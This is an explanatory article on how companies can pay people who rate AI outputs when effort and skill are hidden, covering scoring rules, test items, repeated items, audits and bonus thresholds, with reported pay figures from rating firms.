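# How to pay people who rate AI outputs when their effort is hidden and their skill unequal: comparing raters with one another, or hiring only the best one

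## What is bought when people rate AI outputs, and why is it hard to pay for?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs. The industry calls them annotators, AI trainers, tutors or evaluators; "rater" here means any of them. A rater might read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one, and the company then trains the chatbot to give more answers like the ones raters pick.

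The company wants careful and competent judgement, but it receives only verdicts, and one reached after ten minutes of thought looks the same as a guess. Economists have studied purchases like this since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the company) pays another (the agent, here the rater) for work that the principal cannot watch.

### The job

The simplest rating task is pairwise comparison, in which raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In a second kind of task, raters score a single answer on a graded scale, often with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. Contractors at Mercor, a San Francisco firm that supplies such labour to AI companies, use rubrics to grade how well a system writes a financial memo or drafts a legal brief, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and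 Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. In a third kind, raters write a critique of the answer or a corrected version. When Meta built its Llama 3 models, it gave raters the option of improving the answer they preferred, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

Pairwise verdicts reach the chatbot by one of two routes, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company first fits a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

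exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%. The company adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices, then tunes the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and tunes the chatbot directly on the pairs. With both methods, a wrong verdict pushes the chatbot a little towards the worse answer. Liu and colleagues cite several datasets in which more than 20% of the preference labels are noise, and studies in which noisy or flipped labels made the trained model significantly worse.

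Ratings are also used to test models. Mercor publishes an index of how well AI models do professional work in medicine, law, consulting and investment banking. It scores them on tasks and rubrics that its contractors helped write. A careless rating in such a test misleads anyone who relies on the score, though it doesn't damage the model.

### The raters and their pay

Most AI companies hire their raters through middlemen such as Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier and Micro1, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes as labour brokers for the large laboratories. Mercor told Angelo that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. Its website listed an average rate of $86 an hour and payments of about $2 million a day, or about 23,000 hours of work a day at that rate. These firms commonly pay by the hour, though some platforms pay per finished item.

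Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks these firms, listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour across 49 platforms on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Some people earn $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

At the low end, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour in a survey of 160 American data workers. Two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in Britain who judged chatbot answers for $15 an hour but did 12 unpaid hours of training for every 36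 paid hours, which lowers the effective rate to $11.25. The $50 from job advertisements and the $15 from the union's survey do not contradict each other, because the two sources reach different people. Both figures also cover other kinds of data work, so neither is a wage for rating alone.

Pay varies widely even within one category of work. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs records that, as of 4 December 2026, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised a median of $24. The category is broad enough to include both surgeons and bookkeepers, so the two figures may not be prices for the same skill. Still, the gap suggests that employers have not agreed on what a good judgement is worth.

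In 2025 several employers moved from generalists towards specialists. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale AI, one of the oldest firms in the business, began with many contractors labelling text and images and gradually brought in better-paid people with doctorates and nursing degrees. According to TelecomLive's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*, the company later closed a team of generalists in Dallas and attributed the cut to an industry shift towards expert-level work, though the team had only about a dozen members.

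The largest documented case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which hires raters itself. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from the team that labels data for its Grok chatbot, after telling staff it would shrink its group of generalist tutors, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cites Business Insider. At the same time, xAI announced that it would "immediately" expand its specialist team tenfold. Its website listed tutor pay of $45 to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

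By March 2026 xAI was recruiting portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). In June it paused hiring specialists, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported. The move towards experts is real but uneven, and none of these reports gives evidence that the expert verdicts were worth their higher price.

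### Effort, skill and the missing answer key

An employer cannot see how hard a rater worked on an item, so it cannot pay for the effort directly. Economists call this problem moral hazard. According to Futurism, Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the firm had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs. Tracking software can record that a rater sat in front of two answers for six minutes, but not whether the rater read the second one. Liu and colleagues write in their paper on golden questions that current practice otherwise relies on an "honor code" or on laborious checks by experts.

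Bad faith is only one reason raters do poor work. They also tire, and some employers give them too little time. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers with a set time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Hidden skill (adverse selection) is a separate problem. Raters know better than the employer how able they are, or how much effort a good judgement takes them. Mercor screens applicants with an AI-led interview that its staff then review. Credentials also help somewhat, but a law degree is weak evidence that its holder can find the one bad citation in a brief on shipping insurance. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

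Even if an employer could learn that a rater is right 70% of the time, they would not know whether the rater was highly skilled but making little effort, or less skilled and trying as hard as possible. Better incentives would help in the first case but do little in the second.

Both problems would shrink if the employer could check the verdicts against an answer key, but often there is none. Sometimes the verdict is a matter of taste. Liu and colleagues point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that two people may legitimately prefer different answers, so no "true label" exists. In other cases one answer is better, but it is hard to tell which. For example, a rater may be unable to see from reading a piece of code whether it will run. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), deals with this second case. It assumes that every output has a quality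 one could in theory know, that raters may misjudge it, and that the AI model has more information about the task than they do. The agenda treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own ends produce the result the designer wants.

Differences in taste and lack of effort can produce the same pattern of ratings. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, a rater judges an item carefully with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. Suppose careful raters split 80 to 20 on a pair of answers. A rater who is careful half the time will choose the popular answer with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. A rater who is always careful will choose the popular answer with the same probability on a pair where careful raters split 65 to 35. Unless the employer already knows how divisive each pair is, they can't tell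 the two raters apart from their choices alone.

The employer also can't judge raters by waiting to see how the chatbot turns out, because training mixes the labels of many raters and dozens of metrics measure the result. It can instead plant test items whose answers it already knows, or pay raters according to how their reports relate to one another's (peer prediction), but each method has its own difficulties.

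### A garden, a teenager and a bonus

A simple example shows how hidden effort affects pay. A family goes away for two weeks in summer and hires a teenager to water the garden. The teenager finds watering a nuisance but would put up with it for $20. The plants have a 90% chance of surviving if the teenager waters them and a 50% chance if not, since it may rain. The family will see only whether the plants are alive.

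A teenager paid a flat $20 won't water the plants, since the money is theirs either way. So the family instead offers a bonus B, paid only if the plants survive. Watering raises the chance of the bonus from 50% to 90%, so it is worth the effort only if 0.4 × B is at least $20, which means B must be at least $50. With a $50 bonus, a teenager who waters earns 0.9 × $50 = $45 on average for work that costs them $20. The extra $25 is a **rent**, which is what someone earns beyond the cost of their effort because the effort (or the skill) is hidden.

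The rent would vanish if the family could impose fines. Suppose it paid $25 for a living garden and charged $25 for a dead one. The gap between success and failure is still $50, so watering is still worthwhile, but average pay is now 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $25 = $20, which equals the cost of watering. Few teenagers or raters would accept these terms. The **no-fines condition**, or limited liability, is the rule that payments can't go below zero, so the employer may withhold a bonus but may not take money from the worker.

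Hidden skill adds to the rent. Another teenager lives next door and owns a long hose, so watering is only $10 worth of nuisance. A $25 bonus would be enough, but the family doesn't know about the hose. It offers $50 to be safe and pays this teenager a rent of $35.

When several people are involved, the outcome depends on what each expects the others to do. Suppose the family hires two siblings, Anna and Ben, and promises each $60 if the plants live. Watering costs each sibling $20, and a second watering adds nothing. If Ben doesn't water, Anna does best to water, since 0.9 × $60 − $20 = $34 beats the $30 she would average by doing nothing. Given that she waters, Ben does best not to. This is an **equilibrium**, a state in which nobody gains by changing alone. But Ben watering while Anna does nothing is also an equilibrium, and the family's promise doesn't determine which one will occur. Payments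 that depend on several raters at once have the same problem.

### Two answers and a coin

The same reasoning applies to rating, as a simple model shows. A rater sees two answers, each equally likely to be the better one. The rater puts in effort e, between 0 and 1/2, and forms a private opinion (the signal) that is right with probability 1/2 + e. The rater then gives the employer a report, which need not match the signal. Effort has a cost c(e), which is zero at e = 0 and rises more and more steeply, since the last few errors are the hardest to catch. Payments satisfy the no-fines condition, and the rater maximises expected pay minus cost.

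For a numerical example, let the cost in dollars per item be c(e) = 10e².

| Effort e | Accuracy | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0.00 |
| 0.1 | 60% | $0.10 |
| 0.2 | 70% | $0.40 |
| 0.3 | 80% | $0.90 |
| 0.4 | 90% | $1.60 |
| 0.5 | 100% | $2.50 |

A more able rater has a lower cost curve, say 5e², and reaches the same accuracy at half the cost. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a rater who is careful with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. That rater fits this setup too. If a careful look always finds the better answer, accuracy is η + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η/2, so e = η/2.

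Suppose the employer pays a flat fee w per item. The rater's gain is w − c(e), which is largest at e = 0 whatever w is, so the employer ends up paying for coin flips. At a fee of $2, a rater who works up to 80% accuracy keeps $1.10, while one who flips a coin keeps the full $2. At $20, they keep $19.10 and $20, so flipping a coin still leaves the rater 90 cents better off. A higher fee changes who applies and how happy they are with the job, but not how much effort they put into each item. Hourly pay has the same problem, except that it encourages raters to work slowly rather than rush.

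Many people on flat pay do work carefully. The model leaves out conscience, but if a rater takes a satisfaction in accuracy worth $2 × e per item, the best choice under a flat fee moves from 0 to 0.1, and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The model also leaves out reputation and the fear of losing the job, which probably matter more in practice. But both depend on evidence of how carefully the rater worked. An employer can dismiss a careless rater only after seeing some sign of carelessness, so hidden effort weakens the threat of dismissal just as it weakens a bonus. The threat also depends on how much the rater has to lose. Dismissal is a serious loss to someone on $150 an hour with no comparable offer, but a much smaller one to someone on $15 an hour who spends part of the week waiting unpaid for tasks.

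The employer therefore has to decide how to tie pay to something observable that varies with effort, without paying more rent than the accuracy is worth. It also has to decide whom to hire. One hour of a specialist at $300 costs as much as six hours at the median advertised rate, and the employer must choose between them before knowing how skilled the raters are or how hard they will try.

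## If the right answer comes out later, what payment makes a rater work and tell the truth?

Sometimes the employer learns the right answer later. A rater says which of two programs works, and the employer runs both the next day. A lawyer rates a legal brief, and a clerk then looks up every citation. The employer can then make the payment depend on both the rater's report and the right answer. We assume for now that the employer checks every item.

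### Paying for an honest probability

A rater who is 95% sure that answer 1 is better makes the same pick as one who is 55% sure. To tell them apart, an employer can ask each for the probability r that answer 1 is better, but some payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the employer pays r dollars if answer 1 turns out better and 1 − r dollars if answer 2 does. A rater who believes the probability is 70% expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r dollars. That amount is largest at r = 1, so the rater claims to be certain.

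A **proper scoring rule** is a payment under which raters expect to earn most by reporting the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which pays 1 − (1 − r)² if answer 1 is better and 1 − r² if answer 2 is. A rater whose true belief is q expects

q(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − q)(1 − r²) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The rater controls only r, which appears only in the last term. That term lowers the expected payment unless r = q. The rater who is 70% confident now expects 79 cents for reporting 70% and 70 cents for claiming certainty.

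The logarithmic rule pays ln r if answer 1 is better and ln(1 − r) if answer 2 is, plus a constant. The expected payment changes with r at the rate q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = q, so honest reporting again pays best. A rater who reports 100% and is wrong gets nothing under the quadratic rule, but under the logarithmic rule the penalty for being wrong grows without limit as the report nears certainty, so no constant is large enough to satisfy the no-fines condition.

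*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) starts from a general description of proper scoring rules that goes back to Leonard Savage in 1971. It represents each rule by a curve showing what an honest rater expects to earn at each belief q. For the quadratic rule, the curve is 1 − q(1 − q), which is lowest in the middle. Every proper rule has a convex curve (one that never bends downwards), and every convex curve yields a proper rule. The information gained by looking at an item is worth the curve's average height at the beliefs the rater might hold afterwards, minus its height at the belief held before.

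### Honest but idle

A proper rule rewards honesty from every rater, including one who hasn't looked at the item. Take the quadratic rule with a top payment of $1. A rater who skips the item and honestly reports 50% collects 75 cents for certain. A rater who works up to 80% accuracy reports 80% or 20% and expects 84 cents. The work raises expected pay by only 9 cents, so if the effort costs the rater 10 cents, skipping the item and reporting 50% is the better choice.

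Suppose the employer pays $1 for a right pick and nothing for a wrong one. Guessing earns 50 cents on average and 80% accuracy earns 80 cents, so the work is worth 30 cents to the rater. This rule is also proper, in the weak sense that raters can't do better than name the answer they think more likely, but the employer doesn't learn how sure they were.

In the two-answer model, effort e earns the rater e² under the quadratic rule and e under the plain bonus. The square causes a second problem if effort costs the rater 10e² dollars, as in the earlier example. With a top payment of B dollars, the rater gains Be² from that effort. The rater therefore does nothing if B is below 10 and works to the limit if B is above 10, so no value of B reliably produces 80% accuracy.

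### The bonus for a right answer

Let x be the bonus for a right pick. The rater chooses e to make (1/2 + e)x − c(e) as large as possible. A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate x and raises cost at the rate c′(e), the slope of the cost curve, so the rater keeps working until

x = c′(e).

An employer that wants effort e must therefore offer a bonus of c′(e), and its expected payment is (1/2 + e)c′(e).

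Take c(e) = e²/2, whose slope is e. (Multiplying every figure by 20 gives the dollar amounts for the cost curve 10e².)

| Accuracy | Bonus | Expected pay | Cost of effort | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.080 | 0.280 |

At 80% accuracy, the employer pays 0.24 on average for effort that costs the rater 0.045, so about four-fifths of the pay is rent. Most of that rent, 0.15, is what a rater could earn from the same bonus by flipping a coin. The other 0.045 arises because the employer pays for all the effort at the rate needed to cover the last and hardest bit.

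The rent can prevent worthwhile work. Suppose a right verdict is worth $10 more to the employer than a wrong one, and effort costs the rater 10e² dollars. If the employer could observe effort, it would pay the $2.50 that complete accuracy costs. When effort is hidden, it must pay (1/2 + e) × 20e = 10e + 20e² dollars on average for accuracy worth only 10e dollars. The employer loses money on any effort above zero, so it does best to accept verdicts that are right half the time.

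If the employer checks only one item in ten, the bonus on a checked item has to be ten times as large. The bonus also changes if effort is all-or-nothing, as it may be when the rater either runs the code or doesn't. If the only choices are guessing and 80% accuracy at a cost of 0.045, the bonus x need only satisfy 0.3x = 0.045, so it falls to 0.15 and expected pay falls by half to 0.12. The employer therefore has to know both how much the effort costs and how divisible it is.

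### Fines, and a substitute for them

Fines would remove the rent, as in the garden example. If the employer pays 0.105 for a right pick and charges 0.195 for a wrong one, the gap between the two outcomes is still 0.3, but average pay at 80% accuracy falls to 0.045, which equals the cost of the effort. In the dollar version, the rater earns $2.10 for each right pick and owes $3.90 for each wrong one.

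Raters who live from week to week couldn't pay the fines from a bad run. They would also have to trust the answer key, since an employer that collects fines profits from marking right answers wrong. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, add that unless fines are ruled out, an employer can often shift all the risk onto the worker.

Paying a bonus only when a rater's score on a whole batch passes a threshold can achieve much of what a fine would. Suppose a rater judges 100 items and the employer pays $6 for each right answer beyond the 64th. A rater who works hard enough to reach 80% accuracy earns $96 on average, for effort that costs $90. A rater who flips a coin almost never gets past 64 and earns about two cents on average. Paying $6 for every right answer would have cost the employer $480, so the threshold cuts the careful rater's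 rent (pay above the cost of effort) from $390 to $6. But to set the threshold, the employer has to know well how much effort each level of accuracy costs. If the items prove harder than expected and careful raters reach only 65%, their average pay won't cover their effort.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gain from linking rewards within a single item. Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria, and a careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each one. If the employer scores every criterion and averages the results, with a top payment of $1, the reading earns the rater 5 cents. If the rater instead reads first and then chooses which criterion counts, the reading earns about 33 cents, because there is a 65% chance that it settled at least one. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) extends this to raters who decide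 which criteria to work on, and in that case a nearly optimal rule requires several correct predictions instead of one.

### The strongest incentive for the money

Li and colleagues also found the proper rule that makes looking most worthwhile when every payment must lie between 0 and 1 and the rater either looks or doesn't. Its curve is a V with its point at the prior, the belief the rater holds before looking. When the two answers start out equally likely, this rule is the plain bonus for a right pick.

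The plain bonus can fail completely when one answer is the favourite. Suppose a new chatbot's answer beats the old one's in 80% of pairs, and a rater who reads carefully judges correctly 80% of the time. Even when careful reading favours the old answer, the two answers are equally likely to be the better one, so a rater on a plain bonus loses nothing by skipping the reading and always naming the new answer. The V-shaped rule pays $1 for correctly naming the old answer and 25 cents for correctly naming the new one. Guessing either answer then earns 20 cents on average, while reading carefully earns 32 cents.

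To set those amounts, the employer must know the prior, here 80%. If it doesn't, the quadratic rule compares better with the alternatives. Li and colleagues prove that where the best rule gives a gain of c, the quadratic rule may give as little as c² (0.09 instead of 0.3 in the earlier example). But no single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32c², so for small c every such rule is weak.

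Chen and Yu cap the expected payment instead of each payment, and they assume the employer may not know what evidence the rater might find. With one known kind of evidence, the best rule is again a V. If the rater can keep gathering small pieces of evidence, the quadratic rule is the best smooth rule, and the logarithmic rule is best when the evidence resembles repeated tosses of a coin with unknown bias. A V rewards a further look only if it might change the rater's pick. Suppose a rater is 70% sure of an answer, and a second look would move that to 85% or 55%. The plain bonus pays nothing extra for the second look, because the rater would pick the same answer either way, while the quadratic rule pays a little more on average.

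When raters learn over time, the employer must also decide whether to score interim reports. Li and Libgober (2023) show in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* that a single final report gives the strongest incentive if the evidence a rater may find would settle the question, or if it could favor only one answer (a bug, for example, counts only against a program). In other cases, the employer may need reports along the way.

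Papireddygari and Waggoner look for the cheapest rule that makes a rater do the work when payments have no cap. They treat the rule as a menu of contracts from which the rater picks one. Picking the contract that pays only if answer 2 proves right reveals a belief in answer 2, so any menu amounts to a proper scoring rule. The cheapest menu has one contract per answer, which pays only if that answer proves right, and the amount is inversely proportional to the answer's prior probability.

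The difference is large when raters check the work of a good AI model. Suppose the model's label is right 99% of the time, and a careful look costs the rater 90 cents of effort and always reveals the right answer. Looking raises the chance of a right answer by one percentage point, so a plain bonus must be $90 per right answer, and a rater who looks earns it on every item. The cheapest menu pays $90 for catching an error and 91 cents for correctly approving a label, which averages $1.80 an item.

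Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether raters were right, it must grow without limit as the model's errors become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had found the same for simpler payments, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents this as a problem for any firm that relies on human checkers. The proof doesn't cover the menu, because the menu pays differently for catching an error and for approving a correct label. But half of the rater's income then comes from a $90 prize paid about once in a hundred items, and the employer has to learn the right answer to all hundred.

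### Raters who dislike risk

So far we have assumed that the rater cares only about average pay. But most people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 23 November 2026) shows that this can make them misreport under the quadratic rule. With a top payment of 100, a rater who believes 75% and reports it gets either 93.75 or 43.75, averaging 81.25. Reporting 50% guarantees 75, which a sufficiently cautious rater prefers.

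Apart from payments that ignore the report, only the plain bonus makes honesty the rater's best choice at every degree of risk aversion. It pays a fixed higher sum if the answer the rater reported as more likely proves right, and a fixed lower sum if not. To get exact probabilities by paying money, the employer has to know how risk-averse the rater is and adjust the rule to match.

Risk aversion doesn't always weaken the incentive to work. In one of their examples, a look raises the chance of winning $1 from 50% to 75%. A rater who cares only about the average payoff would put in up to 25 cents' worth of effort to take that look. A rater who values a coin flip for $1 at 41.5 cents would put in up to 26.3 cents' worth, because risk aversion lowers the value of the uninformed gamble more than that of the informed one. As risk aversion increases without limit, the most a rater would put in falls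 to zero.

These rules ask the employer to know different things:

| Work | Aim | What the employer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Strongest incentive, each payment capped | The prior |
| Chen and Yu | Strongest incentive in the worst case, expected pay capped | Which kinds of evidence the rater might find |
| Papireddygari and Waggoner | Lowest expected pay, no fines | The prior, the cost of looking and how informative a look is |
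| Liu and Saona | Strongest incentive, each payment capped, risk-averse rater | The prior and the degree of risk aversion |

An employer can estimate the prior from past items. The effort of examining an item is harder to estimate, because it differs between raters and they have reason to exaggerate it.

### How people respond to these rules

One way to get around risk aversion is to pay raters in lottery chances. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) introduced a rule under which a better report raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however cautious they are.

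*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this on students with an $8 prize. The experimenters told participants the true probability that a red urn had been chosen and asked them to report it. When the probability was 80%, an honest report gave an 84% chance of the prize, a report of 70% gave 83%, and a report of 50% gave 75%. Participants who saw their chances of winning often misreported, usually towards 50%. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), put the error rate above 40%, with only 15% of participants consistently truthful. When the experimenters didn't show the chances of winning, fewer people misreported and their errors no longer leaned towards 50%. A reanalysis of the same data, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed that errors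 leaned towards 50% when participants saw their chances.

Online participants, who are closer to the people who rate AI outputs, did no better. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that the lottery rule led to larger errors than asking people what they believed without paying them for accuracy, and that skill with numbers didn't help.

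Participants in these experiments had little to do beyond reporting a probability, so the results provide little evidence about whether a bonus makes people work. They do suggest that fine-tuned payments for honesty are wasted on many raters. An employer that wants both a verdict and a confidence level may do better to pay a plain bonus for the verdict and ask for the confidence level without paying for it.

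## How much can test items, repeated items and audits do?

An expert who checks every verdict does the rater's job a second time, usually at a higher wage. An employer can save most of that cost by checking only a sample and tying enough pay to the results to motivate careful work on everything else.

### Checking a few items and paying more for each

Suppose that a bonus of x dollars for every right verdict would produce the effort the employer wants. The employer instead checks a random share a of the items and pays x/a for each right verdict among them. A rater with accuracy 1/2 + e then expects to earn

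a × (1/2 + e) × x/a = (1/2 + e)x

per item, exactly as before. As long as the rater can't tell which items count, extra effort pays the same on every item. The average wage bill doesn't change either, so the employer saves the cost of the checks it skips.

What does change is the risk. With an effort cost of 10e² dollars per item, 80% accuracy requires a bonus of $6 when the employer checks everything. For a careful rater with a batch of 100 items, the pay looks like this:

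| Items checked | Bonus per right verdict | Average pay | Standard deviation of pay | Chance of earning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6 | $480 | $24 | almost 0 |
| 10 | $60 | $480 | $76 | almost 0 |
| 1 | $600 | $480 | $240 | 20% |

If the employer checks only one item, one careful rater in five earns nothing for $90 worth of effort, while half of the raters who flip a coin collect $600. Raters who dislike risk will want extra pay to accept this. Raters also have to trust the employer to pick the item at random, since the employer would save $600 by picking one they got wrong.

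If the employer plants test items, no expert has to check the work afterwards, but raters may recognise the tests. Yin and colleagues point out that a rater's effort on an item depends on how likely the rater thinks it is to be a test, regardless of the true share of tests.

Suppose 10% of the items are tests that pay a $60 bonus for a right verdict, and the rater recognises half of them. An item that looks ordinary then has only a 5.3% chance of being a test, so a right verdict on it is worth $3.16 on average, instead of the $6 it would be worth if the rater recognised no tests. The rater's accuracy on these items falls from 80% to 66%. On the tests they recognise, the rater works for the full $60 and gets every verdict right. Accuracy across all the tests is therefore 83%, and the employer concludes that the work is slightly better than the 80% it hoped for.

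### Choosing test items

Liu and colleagues' paper on test items, often called golden questions, sets two requirements. The answer must be certain, because the employer learns little about a rater from a verdict on a pair of outputs that careful people disagree about. The item must also look like ordinary items, or raters will save their effort for the tests. The paper recommends using between a few tens and about a hundred test items, because raters can more easily identify and share a small set.

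To find test items cheaply, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the employer keeps the pairs where the model is most confident. They tried this on six sets of preference data. In most of them, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. An answer key with several errors per hundred items would still deny some careful raters their bonus, so they suggest that experts check the candidate items before anyone uses them.

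They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, to pick the safer chatbot answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were test items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 participants, the test items looked like the other pairs. The other 45 saw the same two test items with an added line telling them which answer to select, as attention checks in surveys often do.

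| Kind of test item | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised items separated good raters from bad by 11 percentage points, and the instructed ones by 7. The four-point difference is less than a third of a question per person, and chance could easily produce it in groups this small. The experiment is evidence that test items can sort raters, but because all participants could earn the bonus, it can't show whether paying for right answers on those items makes people work harder.

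How difficult the test items should be depends on how raters go wrong. Besides the coin-flip model described earlier, Liu and colleagues describe one in which carelessness blurs every judgement a little. The chance of preferring answer 1 is then

1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and θ runs from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for full care.

The two models of rater behavior give very different results on easy items. For each test item in the experiment, the reward model assigned the correct answer a probability above 99.99%. In one item, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media, and one chatbot answer advised against it while the other suggested ways to do it. Under one model, a rater who guesses on half of all items would get such an item wrong 25% of the time. Under the other, a rater with θ = 0.5 would get it wrong only about 1% of the time, but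 would pick the popular answer only 67% of the time on a pair that careful people split 80 to 20. Very easy test items catch people who aren't reading, but mostly miss people who read too quickly to judge close pairs. To catch the second group, an employer needs harder items, and an expert has to spend time establishing the correct answers.

### Asking the same rater twice

When a verdict is a matter of taste, there may be no certain answer to test raters against. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare two ways of monitoring them in such cases. In the first, an expert judges a sample of the pairs, and the employer counts how often the rater agrees with the expert. In the second, which they call self-consistency monitoring, the employer gives the rater some pairs twice and counts how often the two verdicts match.

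In the coin-flip model, a rater who judges a share η of items carefully agrees with the expert with probability (1 + cη)/2. Here c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2), where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers answer 1 and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. The value of c is large when both strongly prefer the same answer. On a repeated item, the rater gives the same verdict again with probability (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where δ is the chance that a careful judgment still ends in a guess.

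Suppose careful raters split 80 to 20 on every pair and the expert always names the more popular answer, so c = 0.6. Let δ be 2%, as in Liu and colleagues' main simulations.

| Share of items judged carefully | Agrees with the expert | Repeats own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 99% |
| 80% | 74% | 89% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

The employer would need about 470 expert checks or about 40 repeated items to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful on 80% of items, with about a 6% risk of error either way. Repeating items works better here because disagreement between people doesn't matter, as long as each rater agrees with themselves.

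Liu and colleagues estimated how divisive the pairs are in four public datasets. In three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), most pairs are close calls, and even an expert who knew exactly how divisive each pair was would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per rater. The pairs in the Skywork dataset are mostly clear, so far fewer checks are enough. Assessing a rater who judges 1,000 pairs a week could therefore take an expert several hundred checks each week. Liu and colleagues remark that the company might then as well hire the experts to do the rating, but it would still need a way to assess them.

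The case for repeating items relies on simulated verdicts, so the 2% is an assumption about how people behave. It could be too low for tired raters comparing two nearly equal answers. But in the example above, one repeated item is still more informative than one expert check as long as δ is below 40%.

A more serious problem is that a rater can be consistently wrong. Someone who always picks the longer answer will repeat every verdict, whether they do it to avoid reading or because they sincerely believe that longer legal briefs are better. The model excludes the lazy case by assuming that inattentive raters answer at random, but a bonus for consistency gives them a reason to adopt a rule instead. If the employer pays only for matching verdicts, always picking the longer answer earns the full bonus with no effort, and careful judgement can't earn more.

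Some of these rules are easy to defeat. Swapping the order of the two answers catches a rater who always picks the one on the left, and leaving a few days between the copies makes it harder to repeat a verdict from memory. But to catch a preference for longer answers, the employer needs test items in which the longer answer is clearly worse. Repeated items therefore usefully supplement test items, mainly by detecting random answers on questions of taste, but they are a poor basis for pay on their own.

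### Paying for each item or for reaching a threshold

After checking n items, the employer can pay in proportion to the share that pass (a linear contract) or pay a fixed bonus if the share reaches a threshold (a binary contract). Liu and colleagues compare each with an ideal in which the employer can see effort directly. In their model, the employer falls short of the ideal because raters dislike uncertain pay and need extra pay to accept it. If raters cared only about average pay and fines were possible, a linear contract would achieve the ideal even with very few noisy checks.

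Under a linear contract, the employer's loss and the variance of the rater's pay both shrink in proportion to 1/n, because luck averages out.

If a rater's effort stays well above the threshold for a bonus, the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck falls exponentially as n grows. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii proved that thresholds achieve this rate, which is the best possible, when the agent chooses among a few distinct levels of effort. But as n grows, luck matters less and a smaller safety margin is enough, so a rater who can adjust effort smoothly cuts back until the risk of missing the bonus matters again. The margin shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). The chance of missing the bonus then falls only as 1/√(n log n), and so does the employer's loss.

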